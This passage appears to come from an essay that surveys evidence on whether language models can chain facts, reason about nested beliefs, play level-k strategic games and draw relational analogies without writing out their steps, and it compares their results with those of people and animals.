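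The result strongly favoured sceptics of deep learning at the time. But the trend rests on three models from one family, and each measurement covers only one layer at a time, so it could miss reasoning spread over several. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. For some, such as those asking for the president of the country with a given anthem, the evidence for both hops was strong at every model size.

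Models could also reach the right answer through a shortcut. Plenty of text about "Imagine" mentions Yoko Ono, so a model can learn to connect the song with her without going through John Lennon. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang and several of the same colleagues removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, then tested 41 models on the rest. Overall success was low, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Success also depended heavily on the kind of middle answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts 82.6% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 6.7% when it was a year. The figures for GPT-4o were 84.5% and 5.7%.

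These figures suggest that models can chain facts in some cases but not in general. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same instability in other studies, across subjects and settings.

### Invented facts

The surest way to exclude shortcuts is to use facts that don't appear in the models' original training text. Balesni and colleagues invented a fictional saga in which, for example, Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such chains and fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on them. For 450 chains, the training included the two-hop question and its answer, to give the models a chance to learn the skill. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The test was whether they could then immediately name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

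GPT-4o and the three smaller models all did no better than chance at chaining the facts when they couldn't write out the steps. They recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well when they could write out the steps.

Balesni and colleagues also used the setup to test the layer-order explanation. They trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, which should have put every pair of facts in the right order. The model still failed. Rewarding it for representing the middle answer, Hay, partway through the pass didn't help either. If order had been the only obstacle, the model should have got about half the questions right even without these measures.

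They hypothesize that the network represents Hay in two different ways. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. Nothing in training makes the two representations match, so the network may be unable to use the result of the first lookup to start the second. This might also help explain the results for years, since text often gives a year as the answer to a question about someone but less often starts from a year and goes on to a fact about it. Both explanations are speculative.

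The same study also contains the best early evidence that models *can* chain facts. Llama 3 8B had already learned real facts in its original training, such as who created Scala. It then learned invented facts that led to them, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It was right about 20% of the time when asked directly who created Nadia's favourite language, or similar questions across 17 sets of invented people. Because these people don't exist, no text could have linked them directly to the answers. The model correctly answered only about 65% of questions about the real facts alone, so it succeeded in roughly three out of ten of the cases where it could have.

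The models also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It is unclear why one natural fact makes so much difference, and Balesni and colleagues said it surprised them. The models' failures may be partly due to fine-tuning, which teaches facts much more artificially than ordinary training does. Someone who saw only the first experiment would have wrongly concluded that language models can't chain facts at all.

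### Greenblatt's tests

In January 2026 Greenblatt avoided the problem with fine-tuning by using only real facts, and made shortcuts unlikely by linking unrelated ones. Hardly anyone writes about Tesla's age at death and radon together, for example. Most of the links are numbers, such as an age or an atomic number, that lead to a US state, an element or the winner of a prize in a particular year. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could recall the facts. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing.

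Models did far better than the research from 2024 suggested. They scored highest with filler, the meaningless count from 1 to 300. The last column shows the three-hop score divided by the two-hop score.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without filler | 46% | 18% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% | 23% |
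| Claude Opus 4 without filler | 17% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% | 40% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, which usually made it answer directly, and marked it wrong whenever it returned any reasoning. Gemini could still have reasoned without the interface showing it, but Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's failure on the four-hop questions is some evidence against this, because hidden reasoning should have made them easy.

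Filler gives the network more positions where it can retrieve facts in parallel, which might raise the chance that one of them has the middle answer early enough for later layers to use. It doesn't add layers, so a result from a late layer still can't reach an early one. Repeating the question several times works about as well as filler.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of many kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, and finds that whether filler helps depends on the kind of filler, the prompt and the task. In one setup for multiplying four-digit numbers, adding Fibonacci numbers improved accuracy by 1.5%, while adding lists of animals or fruits reduced it almost to zero.

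Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt, as tables of every prize-winner or every element, so Opus 4.5 only had to look up one entry after another. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The network therefore has enough layers for at least four dependent steps, but it struggles to retrieve the facts from its own memory in the right order. This is roughly what one would expect from the research on layers.

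Even lookup of this kind seems to need a fairly large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gave three people's birth years, listed who else was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. A small model's failure on a latent reasoning test is therefore weak evidence of what a large model can do.

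### What a third hop costs

With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score is 57% of its two-hop score, and Opus 4's is 23%. These ratios are only a rough guide to the chance that a model can complete one more hop. The three-hop questions use a different mixture of facts rather than adding a step to the two-hop questions, so a model can fail a two-hop question about chemistry prizes and get a three-hop question about state flowers right. Guessing also distorts the ratio when scores are low. GPT-4's ratio is 40%, higher than Opus 4's, but guesses alone could account for most of its 3.9% score. Filler also changes the ratio in opposite directions for Gemini and Opus 4.

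The scores can still be compared with a simple model. Suppose that retrieving the first fact almost always works, and that each further link works with the same probability $q$. A two-hop score is then $q$, a three-hop score $q^2$ and a four-hop score $q^3$. For Gemini, $q = 0.60$ predicts 36% on three hops, close to the actual 34%. For Opus 4, $q = 0.31$ predicts about 10%, and the actual figure is 7%. But for Gemini on four hops the prediction is

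$$0.60^3 \approx 22\%$$

and the actual score was near chance. If the four-hop questions weren't harder in some other way, Gemini's ability didn't just fade at a constant rate with each hop. It ran out, as one would expect if the network had no suitable layers left.

Some of Greenblatt's other questions allow a cleaner comparison. In one set, models had to add two numbers that they could retrieve in parallel, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Gemini got 89% right and Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. In a second set, they had to add two such numbers and then name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Naming an element from its number is easy by itself, yet Gemini's score fell to 36% and Opus 4.5's to 7.3%. The two sets draw on nearly the same facts, so most of the drop must come from having to do the last lookup after the others.

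### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, can follow longer chains. In every question in the table below, the last steps are to find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how many steps come before these. The model was instructed to put its answer in the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

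| The question starts from | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each question here is the previous one with a hop added, so the loss at each step is easier to interpret than in Greenblatt's data. Going from the Danube to Ulm lowered Astra's score only from 35 correct answers out of 50 to 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Going from Ulm to Einstein's birthplace cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. Apparently, adding even a well-known fact to a long chain can lower accuracy substantially. But this is a single chain from a small set of handmade prompts, with only 20 attempts at the first and last questions, so Astra's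 average on six-hop questions could be quite different.

The most likely explanation for the improvement is Astra's architecture. According to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they put a state from a late layer back into an early one. A fact stored only in an early layer would become available again on the next loop, so a second copy would be less necessary.

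OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not to looping. It has also indicated that the longest chain of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Astra can follow about seven times as many simple arithmetic updates as GPT-4 before its accuracy falls to 50%. Depth alone seems unable to explain that, although it might if the main benefit is a second chance to retrieve a fact. A looped transformer is still deep learning, and it still writes nothing down. So if looping caused the improvement, the weakness that Yang and colleagues saw in 2024 was specific to one design and not to deep learning in general.

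### Being right once and being right reliably

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed two questions as tests. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of faces on a cube plus Euler's age at death. With filler, Gemini answered this correctly about 80% of the time, but Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

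Gemini's 80% is a good score for one question, but it got only 36% across the whole set of similar questions. Reliability means being right on close variants as well as on repeated tries, and by that standard none of the models in Greenblatt's tests was reliable even at two hops. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt chose facts that seemed more prominent, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. A person who knew two facts well enough to state them 99% of the time could usually combine them, whichever two they were.

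The strong claim that deep learning can't learn to chain facts internally is therefore false. Llama 3 8B could already do it a little with facts about made-up people, and Astra does it over four or five hops. The weaker claim, that it can't learn to do so *reliably*, is harder to dismiss. Astra got the three-hop question about Belgrade right every time but became unreliable at four hops. But the length at which models become unreliable has been increasing, and these experiments don't show where it will stop.

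It is also doubtful that people would pass. Someone who knows that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon will probably still think "86" before reaching the answer, which makes the reasoning explicit under the definition used here. For Astra's harder questions, a person who knew all the facts might need a minute or two. If AGI only has to match people, failing to chain five unrelated facts instantly is not much of a shortcoming. Everyday examples of layered intuition, such as sensing what one colleague wants another to believe, are different because people do seem to get the answer without going through the steps.

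## Beliefs about beliefs

To study how people work out what others think, psychologists have mostly used stories in which someone is mistaken. In an experiment published in 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Max, who puts away some chocolate and leaves. Someone moves it while he is out, and the children have to predict where he will look. The right answer is the old place, but younger children choose the new one. This tests first-order belief, and children generally learn to pass it between the ages of four and six, according to *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025).

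In 1985 Perner and Wimmer added a second layer. Their best-known story goes roughly like this:

1. John and Mary are in the park, where an ice-cream man says he will stay all afternoon. John has no money with him and goes home to get some.
2. The ice-cream man changes his plans and tells Mary that he is driving to the church.
3. On the way he passes John's house and tells John as well. Mary doesn't know this.
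4. Mary calls at John's house, and his mother says that he has gone to buy an ice cream.

The child is asked where Mary thinks John has gone. The correct answer is the park, because as far as Mary knows, John last heard that the van was there. The van is actually at the church, and both John and Mary know it, so a child who loses track of either layer of belief will say "the church". Step 3 is essential because without it John would believe that the van was in the park, and a child could get the right answer by thinking only about John.

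Children start to pass second-order tests at six or seven. Wang and Wang report that most adults can handle second-order and third-order beliefs, but that performance drops sharply at fourth order. Even these results may overstate people's ability. In 2023 Ross Wilson and colleagues found that people can answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain, and do much worse when the story blocks this shortcut. As with the chess master's mate in three, a correct answer doesn't show whether someone reached it by intuition.

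### Scores on nested-belief tests

Researchers have adapted these stories for language models. ToMi (Matthew Le and colleagues, 2019) and ExploreToM (Melanie Sclar and colleagues, 2025) both go up to second order, while Hi-ToM (2023) goes up to fourth. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the characters in Hi-ToM move objects, miss some of each other's moves, and lie in public or in private. Each question has 15 possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will be right about 6.7% of the time.

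*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 80 Hi-ToM questions of each order. The models could reason step by step in writing.

| Model | Zeroth (the facts) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 93% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 | 100% | 95% | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 89% | 60% | 69% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 94% | 65% | 63% | 59% |

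Lei and colleagues also devised a procedure in which a model rebuilds the story from one character's point of view, then rebuilds that version from the next character's, and so on along the chain. With this procedure, all four models scored at least 97.5% at every order.

Other results looked even better for the models. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with adults on a set of handwritten stories. GPT-4 did about as well as the adults overall and better on the questions labelled sixth order. If these scores mean what they seem to, deep learning has produced layered social reasoning to a depth that few people reach.

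### Effective order

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of these tests, argues that the number of beliefs in a question doesn't show how many layers someone has to keep apart to answer it.

Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in the fridge. Dan leaves the room, and the other three watch someone move the cake to the cupboard. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? The audit builds up the question one person at a time and finds the latest event that determines the answer to each version.

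| Version of the question | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think it is? | The move to the cupboard | Cupboard |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | The move to the cupboard | Cupboard |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | The move to the cupboard | Cupboard |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | Putting it in the fridge | Fridge |

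The question has four nested beliefs but depends on only two events, so its *effective order* is two. In general, if $s_j$ is the event that settles the version with the first $j$ people, then a question about $k$ people has effective order

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

which is simply the number of different events in the list. If all four people had seen the last move together, the effective order would be one. The question about John and Mary has a full effective order of two, because the news about the church settles what Mary thinks and the earlier promise to stay in the park settles what she thinks John thinks.

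You et al. worked out the effective order of the questions at the highest level of each test. For ExploreToM, they included only questions about where something is.

| Test | Nested beliefs | Questions | Average effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

On Hi-ToM, 2.5% is three of the 120 questions. Another 63 have an effective order of two, like the question about the cake, and 26 have an effective order of one. In ExploreToM, the usual reason is that nobody moves the object while a character is out of the room, so the absence doesn't affect what anyone believes.

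A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of higher-order reasoning. A model could get all three of the true fourth-order questions on Hi-ToM wrong and still score 97.5% at that level. The comparison with adults has the same weakness. Street and colleagues' levels count the reader as well as the characters, so their "sixth-order" statements contain only three or four nested mental states. You and colleagues put the average effective order of these statements at 2.0. Some of the stories state the nested belief outright. This part of the audit is less certain than the rest, because a language model identified the relevant events.

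Low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell to 60% at second order, but 60% of the second-order questions in the full test have an effective order of one. Either the model struggles with much simpler problems than the label suggests, or something other than the number of layers is causing the errors. One possible cause is the answer key. Hi-ToM contains two copies of every question, with different instructions, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. These conflicts begin at second order and affect 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. Anyone who answers both copies in the same way can get at most

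$$\frac{2 \times 65 + 55}{240} \approx 77\%$$

of the fourth-order copies right. Lei and colleagues' near-perfect results suggest that the questions they selected mostly avoid this problem. But when You and colleagues tried the same procedure with Gemini 3 Flash on Hi-ToM, it scored 67.5% instead of 98.5%, so the choice of questions, labels and prompts evidently matters a great deal.

### Questions that need every layer

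You and colleagues then wrote their own test, HopToM, with 1,000 questions of full effective order, from first to fifth. Models had to supply an answer instead of choosing from a list. In the main runs, the models answered directly, without being asked for extended thinking, which is the closest this test comes to intuition. Twenty people also answered the questions for three of the stories.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
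|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |
| People | 58% | 32% | 58% | 7% | 12% |

The models' scores fall a long way, but so do people's. At fourth order, participants gave only four correct answers out of 60. They got 42% right on comparison questions that had as many nested beliefs but allowed a shortcut. This supports Wilson and colleagues' suspicion that earlier tests made people look better at reasoning about deeply nested beliefs than they are.

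The comparison is partly unfair to people, who couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the whole text. Participants got only 58% of the first-order questions right, which suggests that many had forgotten who saw what. Even so, they took 24 minutes on average for three stories and 27 questions, so they weren't rushed. If general intelligence required fast fourth-order reasoning about beliefs, most of these people would lack it.

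Second-order reasoning is more relevant to everyday life, but the results are harder to interpret. Seven-year-olds can follow the story of John and Mary, yet adults got only 32% of HopToM's second-order questions right. HopToM's stories have more characters and more changes of belief, so they test memory as well as the ability to think about someone else's thoughts. GPT-6 Sol got 62% right by answering directly, so a model can often answer such questions this way, though this one didn't do so reliably.

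Claude Opus 5.5 was unreliable in a stranger way. On the 500 full-order questions in HopToM's prose stories, it scored 35% when it had to supply the answer and 89% when it could choose from seven options. The other three models changed much less, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse with options. You and colleagues suggest that options give a model clues and let it eliminate wrong answers. That may explain part of the gap, but the wrong options are other states from the same story, sometimes including what a character earlier in the chain believes, so they shouldn't be easy to rule out. Opus may have had much of the information it needed but failed to use it when it had to answer without options.

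The evidence is clearer on how two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, go wrong. When they missed a fourth-order question, Gemma gave the answer to a shorter version of the question 75% of the time, and Qwen 50%. In the cake story, this would be like answering where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. You and colleagues also hid one paragraph at a time from the models to see which one an answer depended on. These errors usually depended on the paragraph that settled the shorter question, while the paragraph that settled the full question had almost no influence. The models were using evidence from the story but had stopped partway along the chain of beliefs.

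As You and colleagues acknowledge, full effective order does not exclude every shortcut. If Carol and then Ben also leave after Dan, and someone moves the cake again after each departure, the question about Dan depends on four events. But one can still reach the correct answer, the fridge, by asking only what Dan thinks. To block this shortcut, the story would need something like the ice-cream man's visit to John's house, such as Dan secretly looking through the window. Gemma and Qwen each got about 10% of the questions right when no such shortcut was available, compared with 64% and 56% when one was. A model that names an early location may also be right by luck, because the deepest belief in HopToM usually depends on one of the earliest events in the story. According to You and colleagues, this could explain why GPT-6 Sol and Opus did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth.

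Writing out the steps helps models considerably. With extended thinking switched on, the four models averaged about 60% at fourth order, compared with 20% when they answered directly. You et al. had the model record only who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, then used a short program to look up the answer. Even without extended thinking, this raised the average to 70% at fourth order and 81% at fifth. The program made no mistakes on 90 questions for which the researchers supplied correct records. The nesting is therefore easy to mechanise, and most of the difficulty is in working out from a story who knows what.

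### Learning second order from first order

Large models have been trained on many stories about people misjudging each other, so their scores can't show whether a network that understands simple beliefs could work out nested ones without being trained on them. Wang and Wang tried to test this by training small networks from scratch. Their main network had 0.37 billion parameters and was trained on about a million short stories in which characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave for good. Every training question was first-order, and the network was then tested on second-order and third-order questions.

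The network learned the first-order questions almost perfectly. With three containers, its accuracy was between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 46% and 69% on third-order ones, depending on the number of characters and how much they overlapped. Random guessing would give 33%. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can spontaneously extend first-order understanding to higher orders, and compare this to the way children develop.

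But random guessing is the wrong comparison. In these stories the answer to "What does Anna think Ben thinks?" is always either Anna's own belief or Ben's. It is Ben's if Anna was still in the room when he left, and otherwise it is Anna's. Let $p$ be the share of questions in which Anna saw Ben leave. A network that ignored Ben and always gave Anna's belief would be wrong only in those cases, and even then it would be right a third of the time, when the two beliefs happened to match. Its accuracy would be

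$$1 - \tfrac{2}{3}p$$

In Wang and Wang's stories, $p$ ranges from about 23% to 40%, which gives an accuracy of 73% to 84%. The trained network did worse than this in five of the six settings and beat it by only about one percentage point in the sixth. A network that picked one of the two characters roughly at random and reported that character's belief would get scores similar to those Wang and Wang found.

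A network trained only to predict what one person thinks would also be expected to ignore Ben. Larger versions, with about a billion parameters, did better and levelled off above 80%, but in some settings a network could still reach that score by ignoring Ben. The experiment doesn't show that networks can't generalize from first-order to second-order beliefs. It would be more informative to report accuracy only on questions where Anna saw Ben leave and the two had different beliefs, since a network that ignored Ben would get all of those wrong.

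### Guessing what others will guess

The question in a belief story fixes the number of layers, but in a strategic situation people have to decide for themselves how many to consider, and too many can be as bad as too few. John Maynard Keynes illustrated this problem in 1936, in a passage that *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes at length, by comparing professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Skilled players therefore try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some people consider even more layers.

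Economists study this with a simple game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on:

$$g_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k \quad\Rightarrow\quad 50,\ 33,\ 22,\ 15,\ \ldots$$

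If everyone reasoned without limit and knew that the others did too, they would all pick 0, but real people don't. Teo (2026) notes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the first guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments centred on about 37. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so someone who picks 0 against ordinary people will usually lose, even if their logic is sound. The best strategy is to think one step further than the others.

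Language models tend to take reasoning about other people's beliefs too far. Teo reports that in *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), models guessed around 18 where people guessed around 37. HSE University, where several of the researchers work, says the five models tested included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Most recent models at least adjust their guesses to the kind of opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play against humans, other AI models, and AI models like themselves. For 21 of them, the typical guess was about 20 against humans and 0 or a little higher against AI. Several older models guessed the same against every opponent. The median guess was always 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which match the guesses expected at levels 0, 1 and 2.

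Kim interprets the change of strategy as a sign of self-awareness, but it has simpler explanations. The game is famous, and a model trained on text about it will have learned both that people usually guess above 0 and that perfectly rational players guess 0. The model needs only to associate "AI" with "rational" to apply these facts. The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, so the experiment provides no evidence about intuition.

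Playing against real people is a better test of whether a model can judge their depth of reasoning. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered models in the two-thirds game against recorded human players. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions. How good that is depends on the size of the group, since each of ten equally good players would win 10% of the time. Newer or stronger models had no clear advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%.

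### Counting levels and reading opponents

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, used less familiar games to separate two skills: reasoning through the levels and working out which level an opponent is on. Many older games can't be used to identify a player's level. Suppose two people are dividing a pile of items and a level-0 player asks for a certain share. A level-1 player's best reply is to ask for whatever is left, and a level-2 player's best reply to that is to ask for the same share as the level-0 player.

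Zhang and Sarkar chose games in which each level leads to a different move. In the first game, two players each ask for a number from 50 to 70 and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 24 if they asked for exactly two less than the other. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, five players sit in a ring, and the best moves at successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence sometimes jumps upward, a model can't succeed just by subtracting the same number each time.

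The four models in the experiment could reason in writing. When they knew the opponent's level, three of them chose exactly the right move between 71% and 93% of the time, depending on the game, even though the right move could be as deep as level 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41% to 54% of the time, but it was nearly always within one level of the right answer. It calculated each step correctly but tended to stop one step too soon.

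When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, they still chose correctly 81% to 91% of the time in the 50-to-70 game and 55% to 66% in the ring. But their accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction where losers also have to pay their bids, and to below 3% in a bargaining game. Against opponents who weren't reasoning strategically, the models often predicted the opponent's move correctly but then chose a move several levels too deep. Models were right more often when they wrote down what the opponent expected of them. The difference was large for Sonnet 4.6 (40% when it did this, 19% when it didn't), but it did this in only 6% of its games.

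Other studies also suggest that models are worse at inferring an opponent's strategy than at responding to it. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports that the best models in its 50 games fully exploited an opponent's strategy only when told what it was. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models picked a level at the start of a repeated game and stayed there, while people revise their expectations as they see what others do. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best current ones.

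This is closer to the everyday skill that sceptics have in mind than a question with four nested beliefs is. Someone in a meeting rarely has to work out a fifth-order belief, but often has to sense how much a colleague has already guessed. It isn't clear that people are consistently good at this either. *Not Yet* (2026) examines tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields without knowing what the other side will do. It reports that people outperformed language models but hardly changed their strategies when models joined the pool of opponents, so their advantage probably didn't come from adjusting to their opponents.

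## Relations between relations and unfamiliar rules

Analogies also have layers, but the layers are relations rather than people's beliefs. Psychologists use the relational matching task to test whether a solver can compare relations. The solver sees a sample pair and chooses which of two other pairs has the same relation between its items. AA matches BB rather than CD because the items in each pair are the same, and EF matches GH rather than JJ because they are different. Neither choice contains an item from the sample, so the solver can't find the answer by looking for a familiar item.

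### Animals and the matching task

Charles Darwin thought that human minds differ from animal minds in degree and not in kind. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that they do differ in kind, because only humans can reason about relations between relations. On their account, animals can learn about relations they perceive, but only people can compare those relations and draw conclusions from the comparison. They think this ability partly explains human language, causal reasoning and understanding of other minds. If so, it is a large part of what makes human intelligence general, which strongly supports the idea that general intelligence needs higher-order reasoning.

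Several species have passed the matching task, which seems to refute Penn and colleagues. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed without any training in symbols, and baboons and pigeons passed a version in which each display holds many items. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by estimating how varied each display looks and picking the one that is about as varied as the sample.

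Entropy, a standard measure of variety, shows how this would work. If a share $p_i$ of the items in a display are of kind $i$, the entropy of the display is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A display of identical items has an entropy of 0, however many items it contains. Sixteen different items have an entropy of 4 bits, but two have only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore struggle to tell small displays of different items from displays of identical ones.

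Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001. Two baboons and two people learned the task with 16 icons in each display, and then the researchers cut the sample to two icons. The change made almost no difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when the icons were different.

That is good evidence about two baboons, but hooded crows did better in a 2015 experiment by Anna Smirnova and colleagues. After practising only matching identical items, the crows went on to match pairs by their relation. Penn and colleagues could give the same reply, since a crow might be sensitive enough to tell 0 bits of entropy from 1. But they hold that the task can't show a grasp of sameness even in principle, so no animal could prove them wrong by passing it.

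Other psychologists objected to the explanation more than to the evidence. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, wrote that the gap looks so wide because all our closest hominid relatives are extinct, and that it was premature to attribute it to a single trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals might get further if they had them too. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, accepted that animals don't reason about relations as people do, but asked whether the difference comes from external symbol systems such as language. Penn and colleagues had already argued that language and culture can't fully explain the gap. The disagreement matters for AI because if Lupyan's suggestion is right, a system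 might acquire the ability by learning to use symbols, which is nearly all that language models do.

Even if Penn and colleagues are right about animals, general intelligence may be possible without this ability. People might have several unusual traits, any one of which would be enough for general intelligence. Penn and colleagues are also writing about rule-based reasoning rather than intuition. They measure minds by how closely they approximate a "physical symbol system", Allen Newell's term for a machine that manipulates structured symbols according to rules, as a computer program does.

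### Learning which features matter

Children also show a kind of higher-order learning that has less to do with analogy. A toddler who has learned the word "cup" can apply it to a cup she hasn't seen before, which is first-order generalisation. After learning a few dozen such words, she may also learn that an object's name usually depends on its shape, not its colour or material. If someone then shows her one strange object and calls it a dax, she will expect other things of that shape to be daxes. This is second-order generalisation, because she is applying what she has learned about which features matter to a category she has seen only one example of.

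In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues showed that this can be taught. Over seven weeks, 17-month-olds played with objects that had made-up names. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in colour and material. When the children then heard a new name for an object, they applied it to other objects of the same shape, which children of that age don't usually do. Outside the laboratory, they also learned the names of objects faster than children without the training.

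A problem with bags of marbles makes the gain easier to calculate. Suppose that each bag holds black and white marbles, and that half of all marbles are black. Someone draws one black marble from a new bag. How likely is the next one to be black? It depends on whether bags tend to be all one colour, which the person can learn only from other bags. In a model that Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2007, a number $\alpha$ represents how mixed the bags tend to be, and the answer is

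$$P(\text{next is black}) = \frac{1 + \alpha/2}{1 + \alpha}$$

If each earlier bag was nearly all one colour, $\alpha$ might be 0.1, and the probability is about 95%. If the bags were well mixed, $\alpha$ might be 10, and the probability is about 55%. The single marble is the same evidence in both cases, but whether it is informative or nearly useless depends on what the person learned from the other bags.

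Neural networks can learn this way too. Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake reported in 2018 that simple networks began to favour shape after seeing as few as three examples of each of four categories. But networks don't always learn what people would. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a large collection of photographs relied heavily on texture, so they tended to label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture had presumably been a good enough guide in those photographs, since training on pictures with misleading textures made the networks rely more on shape.

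Deep learning can therefore achieve second-order generalisation, at least in simple cases. Learning which features matter is harder when each problem has different rules and the only evidence is a handful of examples within it. Researchers have tested language models on such problems since 2023.

### Analogies in language models

Keith Holyoak, who helped write *Darwin's mistake*, was also one of the first to argue that a language model could reason by analogy. In 2023 he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compared GPT-3 with university students. The problems included number puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, analogies between stories, and strings of letters. In one letter problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to change "i j k l" in the same way. The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter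 moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most kinds of problem.

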